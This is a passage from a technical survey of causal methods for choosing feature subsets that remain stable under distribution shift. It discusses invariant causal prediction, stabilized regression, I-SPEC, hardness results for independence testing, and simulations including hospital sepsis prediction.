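Each of the arrows E → X1, E → X3 and Y → X3 may be present or absent, which leaves eight possible graphs. In all eight, conditioning on X1 blocks every path from E to Y that goes through X1. The only other possible path, E → X3 ← Y, stays blocked as long as the subset leaves out X3. Hence {X1} is stable whichever of the eight graphs is correct.

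The subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues can go wrong here. Suppose all three uncertain arrows are present, with these equations:

- Y = X1 + noise
- X3 = Y + s + noise

The noise terms are independent with variance 1, and the shift s is 0 throughout the source. {X1, X3} has the same relationship to Y at every dose, so it passes the test. Its squared error in the source is 1/2, compared with 1 for {X1}, so the search selects it. But its squared error in the target is 1/2 + s²/4, which is greater than 1 once s exceeds about 1.4. The test misses this because varying the dose gives no information about how E affects X3.

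In all eight graphs, X3 and E are independent given X1 unless E has an arrow into X3. The method can test this independence using the unlabelled target data. If the test finds independence, the prover can show that {X1, X3} is stable, and the method uses the more accurate predictor built on both features. If the test finds dependence, and X3 also depends on the label in the source, {X1, X3} is not stable and the method uses {X1}.

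### Averaging over subsets

Pfister and colleagues developed stabilized regression for problems where several subsets seem stable and the data cannot clearly separate them. They applied it to gene activity in mice on low-fat and high-fat diets, to find which genes have the same relationship to a biological process under both.

Like the subset search, the method needs labelled data from several sources and none from the target. It fits a regression on each subset of features and gives the subset two scores. The stability score is the p-value of a test for whether the regression is the same in every source, and the prediction score is based on the squared error. The method discards the subsets that fail the stability test and finds the best predictor among the rest. It then resamples the data many times to estimate how much that subset's prediction score varies by chance, and keeps every stable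 subset whose score falls within that range. The final prediction is the unweighted average of the predictions from the subsets it keeps.

Averaging reduces the damage when one subset passes the stability test by mistake, since that subset gets only a share of the weight. But it can't correct a mistake that all the subsets share. If every source hospital calibrates the same way, the best subsets all contain the lab reading, so the averaged predictor uses it too.

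Pfister and colleagues give conditions under which the stable blanket can be identified from the observed sources. Faithfulness must hold, and whenever E and the label are dependent given a subset, the average label given that subset must differ between at least two of those sources. A shift that changes only the spread of the label around its average would violate the second condition. Their theory also assumes no hidden common causes. Even then, it guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data, so the procedure has no equivalent of the 95% guarantee.

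Searching every subset becomes impractical beyond about 15 features. For larger problems, Pfister and colleagues recommend first screening out features that do not help prediction, then sampling subsets at random. They found that about 1,000 subsets were often enough. One screen they suggest keeps the features most correlated with the label. In the clinic example, this would remove storage time W. Removing W loses useful information if the calibration is stable, but little if it varies, because the lab reading that W helps to correct must then be removed too. The other screen they suggest, the lasso, fits the features together and so can keep W.

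The method can also show which relationships shift. Pfister and colleagues run it with and without the stability test and compare each feature's importance. A feature that matters only in the run without the test probably belongs to the unstable part of the Markov blanket. In the clinic, these features would be X2 and W.

### Searching within the Markov blanket

The two-step procedure of Javidian and colleagues reduces computation by excluding most features at the start. It requires labelled data in which one or more recorded context variables, such as age or hospital, vary.

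The first step is to find the Markov blanket of the label, treating the context variables as possible members. Standard algorithms add variables that remain dependent on the label given those already chosen, then remove any that have become redundant. If the blanket contains no context variable, the label is independent of the context given the blanket, so the procedure returns the whole blanket. In the clinic example, the hospital variable E is in the blanket if calibration varies between hospitals, because E is then a parent of X2, which is also a child of the label. If only storage time varies between hospitals, E is not in the blanket.

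If the first step finds a context variable, the second step tests, for every subset of the blanket's features, whether the label is independent of the context given that subset. The procedure returns the passing subset with the lowest source error. If none passes, it abstains, since this suggests that the context has an arrow into the label or that another assumption fails.

Javidian and colleagues make assumptions similar to those of Magliacane and colleagues, including faithfulness, and also allow hidden common causes. They prove that the standard algorithms find the correct blanket despite hidden causes, given unlimited data. Because they also prove that the best stable subset lies inside the blanket, restricting the search to the blanket these algorithms find does not exclude that subset.

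Javidian and colleagues ran the procedure on as many as 100,000 features, selected from a cancer dataset with 400,000, but a large Markov blanket has too many subsets to search. On the cancer data, one version returned 80 features. A set of 80 has about 10²⁴ subsets, so a blanket of that size is usable only if the first step can return it whole. Javidian and colleagues expect blankets of ten features or fewer in many problems.

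The procedure has a more serious weakness when a context variable is constant in the labelled data. In the example with the drug dose, E never varies within the source, so the first step cannot detect that E belongs to the blanket. C is not in the blanket, because X1 separates it from the label. The procedure would therefore return {X1, X3}, the same unstable subset that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' search selects. Javidian and colleagues discuss a similar case and suggest adding labelled data from the target, which a hospital can sometimes supply. Without such data, they say, the problem becomes finding a Markov blanket with missing data.

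### Using a partly known graph

I-SPEC, the method of Subbaswamy and Saria, learns as much of the graph as the data allow and lets the user decide which shifts to guard against. It normally uses labelled data from several source domains and needs no data from the target domain. It allows hidden common causes but assumes faithfulness and the same graph in every domain.

The first step pools the sources, adds E as a variable that nothing else can cause, and runs the standard FCI algorithm. FCI uses independence tests to choose which variables to connect, then applies rules to orient the connections. The result is a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the graphs that the tests cannot tell apart. A circle at the end of a connection means that some of these graphs have an arrowhead there and others do not. For example, if exposure and severity are the only two variables and are dependent,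 their connection has a circle at each end because the data cannot show whether exposure causes severity, severity causes exposure, or a hidden variable affects both.

The user then declares which variables' mechanisms may shift. The candidates are the variables that E may point to in the partial graph. In data on intensive care deaths from three hospitals, there were 12 candidates. Subbaswamy and Saria declared only two, the type of admission and the simulated time of day of lab measurements. They reasoned that a change in a physiological variable may reflect a real difference in treatment, and that predictions should respond to that difference.

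The last step looks for a predictor that is stable whichever compatible graph is true. Like graph surgery, it considers distributions of the label under an intervention on the declared variables. For each set of other features, it checks whether the partial graph is enough to express this distribution in terms of the source data. It fits the resulting formulas and keeps the one that is most accurate on held-out data. In an example similar to the earlier one with V, X and Z, it recovers a formula of the form P(y | v) · P(z | x, y), whereas a search for stable subsets finds only P(y | v).

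Subbaswamy and Saria prove that, if the partial graph is right, every distribution the procedure returns is stable under shifts in the declared variables. They also prove that the procedure finds every stable subset that a method based only on comparing datasets could find from the same input. The procedure may still miss some stable interventional distributions, because nobody had proved that the algorithm it uses to derive the formulas always finds a formula when one exists.

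Declaring the possible shifts makes clear what the guarantee covers. Suppose several hospitals use different X-ray equipment but follow the same imaging protocols. A method that only compares their data might find a predictor that is stable across equipment but fails where protocols differ, and its developers would have no warning. With I-SPEC, they can declare that both equipment and protocols may shift, though the guarantee does not cover any shift they leave out. They can also use data from a single source, relying on their own knowledge to say what may shift.

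### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Labelled sources | Unlabelled target data | Hidden common causes | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | Several | Not needed | Not between the label and its parents, unless it uses the harder test | Every subset of a small set; screening needed for more |
| Subset search | Several | Not needed | Allowed if a stable subset still exists | 10 in under 2 seconds; 30 with the greedy version |
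| Theorem prover | One or more | Needed | Allowed | About 7 variables, including context |
| Stabilized regression | Several | Not needed | Excluded by its theory | About 15; more with screening |
| Search within the Markov blanket | Context must vary in the labelled data | Not needed | Allowed | Up to 100,000 tried, but few can be in the blanket if it needs searching |
| I-SPEC | Several, or one if the user knows what may shift | Not needed | Allowed | 18 in the intensive care data |

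Of these procedures, only the theorem prover uses unlabelled target data to check for a shift that never occurs in the sources. I-SPEC can guard against such a shift if the user anticipates it. The others assume that no such shift occurs or that it does not matter.

### Testing groups of subsets together

Much of the computation goes into testing subsets that make the same predictions. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* reduces this work by grouping those subsets and searching the groups. In the clinic, adding W to a subset without X2 doesn't change the predictions, so the eight stable subsets form four groups, which use only exposure, only symptoms, both, or neither.

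Grouping equivalent subsets saves the most work when the graph consists mostly of chains. Suppose ten features form a single chain leading to the label. Once we know the value of the chosen feature nearest the label, those further away add no information about the label. The 1,024 subsets therefore form only 11 groups, one for each possible nearest feature and one for the empty set.

To find the groups, the algorithm starts with the label's neighbours in the graph, because no neighbour can make another redundant. For each choice of which neighbours to include, it works out how the remaining features are connected to the label and repeats the process. If most features lie on chains, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of features, whereas the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

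The grouping requires a graph, but data alone usually identify only a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. The class is enough for grouping, because whether one feature makes another redundant depends only on those independences. The class alone does not show which groups are stable, because stability also depends on which variables have arrows from E.

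## Proved limits when the graph is unknown or wrong

A search for stable subsets can fail for four reasons. The source data may lack the necessary information, statistical tests may give wrong results even when the data contain it, the search may take too long, or there may be too few labelled target patients to choose between the candidate subsets. Drawing the graph by hand avoids the search, but then a single missing arrow can make the error grow without limit.

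### What source data cannot reveal

Data from a single domain usually identify only a Markov equivalence class of graphs, even under faithfulness. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) explains that the graphs in a class have the same direct connections between variables and the same places where two variables that are not directly connected both point into a third.

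In the clinic, this is enough to establish that severity Y and storage time W both affect the lab reading X2. But it leaves three possible arrangements for exposure X1, severity and the symptom score X3:

- X1 → Y → X3
- X1 ← Y → X3
- X1 ← Y ← X3

Because the clinic's equations are linear and its noise is normal, nothing else in the data can separate them.

The ambiguity is harmless if only the lab reading shifts, since {X1, X3} is stable in all three graphs. It matters if X1 shifts. Suppose X1 is the level of a pollutant in the blood, and levels at the target hospital are higher by d. Every stable subset must include X1 if the pollutant causes the disease, but must exclude it if the disease makes the body retain the pollutant. The table gives the squared error at the target for models trained at the source, under the first two arrangements.

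| Features | X1 causes the disease | X1 is an effect of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 + d² |
| X3 | 2/3 + d²/9 | 2/3 |

Each choice is wrong under one of the graphs. More source patients would not help determine which graph is correct, but unlabelled target records would, because the average symptom score rises with the blood levels only if the pollutant is a cause.

Data from several sources narrow the possibilities only for mechanisms that vary between the sources, so subsets with X2 pass every test if all the source hospitals calibrate alike. Under Pfister and colleagues' condition, any shift that makes a subset unstable must also change the average label given that subset between at least two sources. In the clinic, two hospitals with different values of c satisfy this condition if only calibration can shift. If the scoring of symptoms can also shift but every source hospital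 scores them alike, the condition fails and {X1, X3} looks stable when it isn't.

Even a mechanism that does vary can escape notice. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, discuss an example with one cause X and one effect Z of the label:

- Y = X + noise
- Z = b · Y + noise

X and the noise in Y each have variance 1/2, and the noise in Z has variance 1. The slope b is 1/2 in one source and 2 in the other. The best prediction of Y from Z is b/(b² + 1) times Z, which is 0.4·Z in both sources. Its squared error is 0.8 in the first source and 0.2 in the second, which averages to 0.5, the same as the error of predicting from X. A search that compares only average labels therefore does not favor X over Z. If b is −1 at the target, the prediction 0.4·Z has a squared error of 2.12, while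 predicting from X still gives 0.5. A test that also compares the spread of the residuals would detect this shift.

A procedure that returns only true causes can also miss a cause that shifts at the target but not across the sources. In an example from Kostin and colleagues, the label is the sum of two causes and noise, all with variance 1, and the sources differ only in the first cause. Invariant causal prediction returns only that cause. If the mean of the second cause is higher by t at the target, the mean squared error there is 2 + t².

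Subbaswamy and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that methods for extracting invariances from many datasets can guarantee good worst-case performance at new hospitals that resemble a mixture of the training hospitals.

### Why no test of stability works in general

Even if the sources differ in the right ways, the search must still determine from a finite sample whether the label is independent of E given each subset. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test can do this without further assumptions.

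Suppose the features in S are continuous. At any sample size, a test that wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, also rejects it at most 5% of the time when it is false. Such a test detects dependence no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. Shah and Peters note that the theorem covers comparisons of two conditional distributions, which stability tests make. It holds even if all the variables are bounded.

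He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, explain the reason with an example. Let C be a normally distributed number and let D be its thirtieth decimal digit. Set A = D + noise and B = D + noise, with independent noise terms of variance 1. A and B have a correlation of about 0.89, and C does not appear to explain it. Yet A and B are independent given C, because C determines D. A valid test must usually accept conditional independence here, so it must also usually accept it for data that look the same but in which A and B are dependent given C. Shah and Peters show that every conditional dependence has a conditionally independent counterpart of this kind.

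Assumptions that exclude such cases make testing possible again. For example, the 95% guarantee of invariant causal prediction assumes that the label is a linear function of its parents plus normal noise. Testing is also possible when the features have only a few possible values, because we can compare the hospitals separately at each value. But 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so most would contain no patients.

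Shah and Peters propose a test of whether Y is independent of E given S that needs a milder assumption. It regresses Y and E separately on S, then checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. The test is valid in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. It can miss some shifts. For example, if one hospital's patients are more severely ill than expected at high exposure and less ill than expected at low exposure, the two differences can cancel in the average.

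Tests also often fail on ordinary data, for reasons other than contrived digits. In a study of a popular kernel-based test, He and colleagues traced false rejections to errors in the regressions. If a regression doesn't remove all of the influence of S, what remains appears in both sets of residuals and makes them look dependent. They also found that tuning the test to detect more dependence tends to produce more false rejections.

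In a search for stable subsets, a false rejection discards a good one. In the earlier example, where severity is X1² plus noise and average exposure differs between domains, a test based on straight-line regression will reject {X1} given enough patients. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that tests with fewer assumptions avoid such mistakes but detect less when the simpler assumptions are correct.

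### Weak dependences and near-cancellations

A missed dependence is more dangerous, because an unstable subset then passes the test. Suppose two source hospitals have calibrations of −0.1 and 0.1, with 100 patients each. If we regress severity on all four features and compare the average residuals at the 5% level, we detect the shift only about 13% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 1,200 patients per hospital. When the test misses the shift, a search for the most accurate subset that passes picks all four features, and at a target with c = 5 the error is about 3.1 instead of 0.5.

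Faithfulness rules out exact cancellations between paths, but a near-cancellation looks the same in a small sample. To measure how common near-cancellations are, Uhler and colleagues generated random graphs with linear effects drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. They looked for pairs of variables whose correlation, given some set of other variables, was close to zero even though the graph implies they are dependent. With ten variables, each connected to two others on average, about 90% of the models had such a correlation within 0.01 of zero, and about 70% had one within 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 with 80% probability takes about 78,000 samples.

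Ruling out weak effects helps if the graph is a tree, where only one path joins any two variables. It makes hardly any difference in graphs with many paths between the same variables, because strong effects can also cancel each other out. These percentages overstate the danger for any one search because they include every model with at least one near-zero correlation, even though the search may never need to test it.

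Such errors affect both graph learning and feature selection. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) studies the PC algorithm, a standard method that builds a graph from independence tests. In one example, two paths cancel, and the resulting wrong graph contradicts the test results, so a user could notice the problem. In another, a total effect of only 0.04 leads to a wrong graph that checking against the test results cannot reveal. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) shows that sampling error alone can make a member of the label's Markov blanket look independent of the label.

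More conservative algorithms can reduce these errors. In *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026), a conservative version of the PC algorithm kept false discoveries near zero on simulated data that violated faithfulness, while three standard algorithms made mistakes.

### Why the search can take too long

With unlimited data, every test would give the right answer, but there would still be 2ᵖ subsets of p features to check. Gu and colleagues prove that no shortcut works in every case, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

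When the variances and covariances in two sources are known exactly, deciding whether any subset of features has the same nonzero best linear predictor in both is provably NP-hard. An algorithm that always decided this in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the number of features, p) would also yield fast algorithms for a huge class of other problems, including many that have resisted decades of effort. If P ≠ NP, as conjectured, no such algorithm exists.

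The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a search for a stable subset. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find values for the letters that satisfy every clause. The translation works as follows:

1. For each clause, create seven features, one for each combination of its three letters' values that satisfies it. Add one extra feature, so that k clauses give 7k + 1 features.
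2. In the first source, make the features uncorrelated and give each a coefficient of 1. The best predictor from any subset is then the sum of its features.
3. In the second source, choose the covariances so that this sum is still the best predictor only if the subset contains the extra feature, exactly k others, and no two that conflict. Features conflict if they belong to the same clause or give some letter opposite values.

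A stable subset therefore gives one way to satisfy each clause without contradictions, and so solves the puzzle. A fast algorithm for finding stable subsets would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

The problem stays hard even if we know that the sources differ enough to identify the right subset, though the proof uses a randomized reduction. It also stays hard if each feature is correlated with only a few others, or if we accept coefficients that are only close to those of a stable predictor. In the worst case, we can check all subsets below some size and learn nothing about whether a larger stable subset exists, which is a problem for greedy searches that add one feature at a time.

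The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and hospital data may be easier. When the Markov blanket has only ten features, we can still check all 1,024 subsets. The theorem also doesn't apply when the graph is known and has no hidden common causes, because we can then find the stable blanket quickly by following arrows.

Gu and colleagues also propose a faster method that works under an extra condition. For each feature j, it examines only the subsets that contain j and have at most k members, and measures how much each subset's best predictor varies between the sources. The smallest variation becomes the feature's weight, w(j). The method then chooses coefficients β(j) to minimize

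pooled squared error + γ · Σ w(j) · |β(j)|

With γ = 0, this is ordinary pooled regression. Increasing γ gradually shrinks the coefficients of features whose relationship to the label varies, so the user can choose a compromise between source accuracy and stability. For 100 features and k = 2, the search covers 5,050 subsets rather than about 10³⁰.

With a large enough γ, the method recovers the stable predictor if every feature in it also belongs to some stable subset of at most k features. In the clinic example, k = 1 is enough because {X1} and {X3} are each stable. But k = 1 isn't enough in the earlier example where income affects exposure, both affect severity, and the mechanism for exposure shifts. Neither cause is stable there without the other, so the method would penalize both with k = 1 and neither with k = 2.

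### How many labelled target patients are enough

A few labelled patients from the target hospital can help choose between candidate subsets. Kostin and colleagues work out how many it takes for linear regression when source data are plentiful. Each of N candidate subsets gives one predictor trained at the source. The margin Δ is the difference in target error between the best candidate and another one. With n labelled target patients, their procedure can match the best candidate if it has a small error itself and its margins over the others are at least of order

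log(N)/n

By comparison, a regression trained only on the target patients has an excess error of order p/n, where p is the number of features. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target patients has a weaker guarantee, because the margin may need to be of order √(log(N)/n).

The procedure splits the target patients into two halves. It fits a regression to the first half and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from the regression's. If no candidate remains, it returns this regression, which protects against source models that would make its predictions worse. Using the second half, it combines the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discards those too far from the average, and repeats until nothing changes. The proof requires n to be at least of order p · log(p), so it doesn't cover cases with fewer labelled patients than features.

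Kostin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for two candidates. If n is below some constant divided by Δ, every method has, in some cases, an excess error of at least Δ/8 with a fixed positive probability, even with unlimited source data. A method that must pick one of the two can pick the worse one. Whether the log(N) factor is necessary with more candidates is an open question.

Large shifts make it easier to choose between a stable subset and an unstable one. When a shift adds an offset of size t to some features, the error of an unstable subset typically grows in proportion to t², while the error of a stable one stays fixed. The number of labelled patients needed to tell them apart therefore falls in proportion to 1/t². In the clinic, the stable blanket has an error of 1/2 and the full model has an error of 1/3 + c²/9. These errors differ by 0.06 at c = 1 and by 2.6 at c =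 5, so the choice takes about 47 times as many patients at c = 1, although a wrong choice there adds little error. A larger shift doesn't help to choose between two stable subsets such as {X1} and {X1, X3}, whose errors differ by 1/2 for every c.

Causal knowledge helps by reducing the number of candidates. With a known graph, known shifts and no hidden common causes, one candidate is enough. With hidden common causes, Kostin and colleagues note that there may be up to 2^(p/4) candidates even when the graph is fully known. The logarithm of that number is about 0.17·p, so the guarantee is only a constant factor better than the one for learning from the target patients alone, unless the first step eliminates most of the candidates.

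### What a wrong arrow costs

People who draw the graph themselves avoid the search, but they may leave out an arrow. Suppose the clinic's graph omits E → X3, and the target hospital scores symptoms higher by d. As in the drug-dose example, the supposed stable blanket {X1, X3} then predicts worse than the parent X1 alone once d exceeds about 1.41.

The safest subset depends on which arrow the graph omits. The table shows the squared error at the target when the omitted arrow adds an offset of d to one variable.

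| Overlooked arrow | X1 | X3 | X1, X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E → X1 | 1 | 2/3 + d²/9 | 1/2 |
| E → X3 | 1 | 2/3 + 4d²/9 | 1/2 + d²/4 |
| E → Y | 1 + d² | 2/3 + d²/9 | 1/2 + d²/4 |

Predicting from the parents alone gives full protection against overlooked shifts in the features, but it is the worst choice if the disease mechanism has shifted. The symptom score is valuable in that case because it depends on the patient's actual severity.

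An unnecessary arrow usually adds less error than a missing one. If someone draws E → X3 when symptoms do not shift, they drop the symptom score and the error rises from 1/2 to 1, however much the hospitals differ. So it makes sense to include doubtful arrows from E to features. Deciding whether to include a doubtful arrow from E to the label is harder, because including it leaves no stable subset.

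### How accurate learned graphs are

Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, tested how well neural networks recover graphs from simulated data. In one experiment, they made the task as easy as they could by using graphs with only five variables, generating the data with functions of the same type as the networks, and scoring every possible graph instead of searching. Even with 8,000 samples, almost 25% of the edges were wrong on average. They recovered the correct equivalence class for 35 of the 90 datasets, only one more than with 2,500 samples. The datasets with the weakest dependences needed the most samples.

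They also compared four published methods. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of reported edges that are correct with the share of true edges found. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCDI | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| BayesDAG | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| DiBS | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| SDCD | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

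An edge error rate does not translate directly into a rate of wrong feature choices. A mistake far from the label may change nothing, while one reversed arrow between the label and a shifted feature can make the chosen subset unstable. Edge error rates also don't cover the arrows out of E, which someone must still supply for any shift that the sources don't contain.

Graphs from experts or language models are harder to score because the true graph for a real hospital is rarely known. Olko and colleagues note that experts can often supply only a partial, noisy and biased graph. The diabetes graph discussed earlier, in which slow healing is a cause of the disease, shows that a doubtful arrow can connect directly to the label.

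### Using several plausible graphs

Someone unsure which graph is right can list the plausible ones and use only feature subsets that are stable in all of them. If the clinic is unsure about E → X3, the best choice is then {X1}, which has an error of 1 whether or not symptoms shift. If they don't shift, that error is 1/2 higher than necessary. The chosen subset is guaranteed to be stable as long as the true graph is on the list, but a longer list leaves fewer subsets to choose from. Sometimes none remains, as when X1 shifts and might be either a cause or an effect.

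Kostin and colleagues take the opposite approach when labelled target patients are available. They collect the largest stable subsets from each plausible graph, including those that are stable in only one, and use the labelled patients to choose between them. For the doubtful arrow E → X3, the candidates are then {X1, W} and {X1, W, X3}, which predict the same as {X1} and {X1, X3}. If symptoms don't shift, the larger subset's error is lower by 1/2. If they shift by 3, the smaller subset's error is lower by 1.75. At a shift of 1.5 the errors differ by only 0.06, so choosing reliably would take about 28 times as many labelled patients as at a shift of 3, though a wrong choice would add little to the error.

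## Experiments in which researchers imposed or controlled the shift

When researchers impose a shift, they know which mechanism changed and by how much. They can therefore test whether a method works when its assumptions hold, and measure how large a shift must be before a stable subset of the features predicts better than all of them. Because they chose the shift, they can't learn from these experiments whether real hospitals differ in the same way.

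### Random graphs with shifts of different sizes

Magliacane and colleagues tested their theorem-prover method on 200 random linear models. Each had three measured variables, including the label, and up to two hidden common causes. Two context variables shifted some of the measured variables. One of them distinguished the source from the target and never affected the label directly.

The baseline was the subset of features from which a random forest predicted best in the source domain. The proposed method accepted a subset if the prover found more evidence for its stability than against it. With 1,000 samples per setting, the method gave an answer for 121 of the 200 models, and on those it predicted better than the baseline when the shifts were large.

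They then multiplied the shifts by factors between 0.1 and 100. The method did worse than the baseline at 0.1 but better at larger factors, and its advantage grew with the shift. In their settings, a factor of 0.1 makes a typical shift about as large as the noise in one variable. In the clinic, all four features together still beat the stable blanket at a shift of that size, so the method's worse result at 0.1 is what we would expect from the theory.

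The comparison leaves out the 79 models for which the method abstained. Anyone who needs a prediction in every case would have to use another method for those, and if they used the baseline, they would see no improvement on those models.

Pfister and colleagues ran two simulations of stabilized regression, which averages regressions fitted on the most accurate feature subsets that pass a stability test. Each simulation used 1,000 random linear models, with five source domains and ten target domains per model. The shifts moved the means of some variables by up to 1 in either direction in the source domains and by up to 10 in the target domains.

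| | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 | 1,000 |
| Variables that shift | 4 features chosen at random | Each child of the label, with 90% probability |
| Samples per domain | 250 | 100 |
| Models where the Markov blanket is stable | 542 | 643 |
| Models where it is not | 458 | 357 |

In the first simulation, no child of the label shifted in 542 of the models, so the Markov blanket was stable. In those models, stabilized regression predicted about as well as ordinary regression on the pooled sources, so testing for stability did little harm to accuracy when it was unnecessary. In the other 458 models, stabilized regression predicted the targets best. The second simulation showed the same pattern.

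The researchers also checked which features stabilized regression selected. In the first simulation, 386 models had some features in the stable blanket and others only in the Markov blanket. Stabilized regression identified the stable blanket better than any competing method. Comparing its results with and without the stability test was the best way to find the unstable features.

This design strongly favours stable subsets, because the target shifts are typically ten times the source shifts. If we rescale the clinic's formula for pooled regression to the noise in these models, which has a standard deviation of 0.5, pooling beats the stable blanket when the target shift is below about 1. Only a tenth of the target shifts were that small. If the researchers had drawn the target shifts from the same range as the source shifts, pooling would nearly always have beaten the stable blanket, judging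 by the formula.

### A follower who chooses the shift

Kühne and colleagues simulated their game, in which a follower changes some features after a leader publishes a predictor. The label Y has two parents, X1 and X2. It also has a child that the follower can't change, X3, and one that the follower can, X4. The last feature, X5, is an effect of X4. The linear version of the model is:

- X1 = 1.1·X2 + 0.3·noise + shift
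- Y = X1 + 0.8·X2 + 0.4·noise
- X3 = 1.2·Y + 0.5·noise
- X4 = 1.4·Y + 0.55·X2 + 0.2·noise + shift
- X5 = 1.3·X4 + 0.2·noise

X2 and all the noise terms have variance 1, and the follower can choose each shift freely between −b and b.

The errors follow from these equations. Predicting from the parents leaves only the noise in Y, so the squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. The stable blanket adds X3, which reduces the error to 0.083. Neither error depends on b. Using all five features gives an error of 0.016 when nothing shifts, because X4 is a very precise measurement of the label. But the prediction then changes by 0.57 for each unit of X4. A follower who wants low predictions will lower X4 by the full amount b, which raises the error to 0.016 + 0.33·b².

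| Features | b = 0 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 (parents) | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| X1, X2, X3 (stable blanket) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| All five | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.099 | 0.345 |

The predictor with all five features performs worse than the stable blanket once b exceeds about 0.45. X4 has a standard deviation of about 3.3, so a shift of that size would be easy to miss in a plot of the data. A feature that predicts very well gets a large weight, so even a small shift in it greatly increases the error.

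Kühne and colleagues represented the follower with neural networks trained either to lower the average prediction or to raise the leader's error. Both kinds of follower produced this pattern. The results barely changed when each person chose their own shift instead of one follower choosing for everybody.

In a nonlinear version, the leader had to fit each predictor to 50,000 samples. The stable blanket still had a lower error than the parents at every b, but both errors now rose somewhat as b increased. The ideal predictor based on the parents has an error of 0.16 whatever the follower does, so the increase in the parents' error came entirely from imperfect fitting. The follower had moved people to values where the fitted function was inaccurate.

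For the stable blanket, about 80% of the increase between b = 0.25 and b = 1 occurred instead because the prediction problem itself became harder, as the formula E[Var(Y | S)] allows. In this version, X3 equals tanh(1.2·Y) + 0.45·Y² plus noise. The average value of X3 hardly changes with Y when Y is near −0.7, so X3 carries little information about the label there. The follower lowered X1, which moved many people to values of Y where X3 is less informative.

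### When the label's own mechanism changes

In all these simulations, E had no arrow into the label. Goddard and Xiang simulated a case where it did, to test environment-label separation, which uses an unshifted child of the label and unlabelled target records. The label had one to five parents. The coefficients linking them to the label were between 1 and 2 at the sources, but between −4 and 0 at the target. The parents' averages also changed from positive to negative, while the mechanisms of the label's children stayed the same.

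With a yes-or-no label and one child, the method was right about 95% of the time. An ordinary neural network averaged about 45%, and a version of stabilized regression adapted to classification averaged about 50%. Stabilized regression could usually only guess, because it rarely found a subset that passed its stability test. That test result is correct, since no subset is stable here.

Goddard and Xiang also tried labels with up to six values. Their method again did best, but it lost accuracy when the label had only one child and the method had to assume a form for the label's probabilities.

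### Simulated lab-ordering policies for real patients

Subbaswamy and colleagues used real patient records and simulated only the shift. Their data cover 278,947 hospital encounters that began in one hospital's emergency department over four years. The task was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, which occurred in 2.3% of the encounters. The features were age, gender, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, the result of a blood lactate test, and whether doctors had ordered that test.

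Hospitals differ in when they order lactate tests, so in the assumed graph the shift enters at the test order, whose parents are sepsis and demographics. To imitate another hospital, the researchers first estimated how likely each kind of patient was to get a test under the existing policy. They then chose a new policy and gave each patient's record the weight

(probability of the actual order decision under the new policy) / (its probability under the existing policy)

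If the new policy tests septic patients half as often, for example, each tested septic patient counts half as much. The researchers created 100 such datasets and compared four logistic regression models:

- The unconstrained model used every feature as it appeared in the training data.
- The conditioning model left out the lactate results and the test order.
- The interventional model used graph surgery. It learned from the lactate results, but did not treat the order itself as evidence of sepsis.
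- The worst-case model trained on reweighted data that imitated the most harmful ordering policy. This is the counterfactual level of the hierarchy.

In one set of experiments, the researchers varied only how strongly sepsis affected the chance that a test was ordered. All three stable models had better Brier scores than the unconstrained one whenever the odds of a test for septic patients were less than about 2.7 times the odds for other patients. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The worst-case model had the best worst-case score of the four, and its score hardly varied between policies. The results were similar when the researchers varied the whole ordering policy.

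The ranking changed when the researchers scored the same models by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The worst-case model now did worse than the interventional one. It had been trained against the policy that was hardest under the Brier score, which may not be the hardest under log loss. The theorem that guarantees a worst-case optimum also requires a bounded loss, and log loss has no upper limit.

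The two measures differ most for confident mistakes. Suppose two models give a patient with sepsis predicted probabilities of 1% and 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.998, but their log losses are 4.6 and 6.9. When only 2.3% of patients have the disease, many predictions are this small, so a model trained on the Brier score can do badly on log loss.

The ranking also depends on whether we care about the worst policy or the average one. Even by the Brier score, the worst-case model had only a slight advantage at the hardest policy. The interventional model improved when doctors ordered more tests for septic patients, probably because more of those patients had a lactate result to learn from. The worst-case model did not improve. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the interventional model may be preferable on average, though they point out that an average hospital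 is hard to define.

Some of the simulated policies are implausible. At one end of the range, the odds of a lactate test were about 400 times higher for patients without sepsis than for patients with it. Doctors commonly order the test because they suspect sepsis, so guarding against the worst case in this range may mean guarding against policies that no hospital follows. The assumed graph also omits an arrow from vital signs to the test order, although a fever or a fast heart rate is an obvious reason to order the test.

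### Gene knockouts and diets in mice

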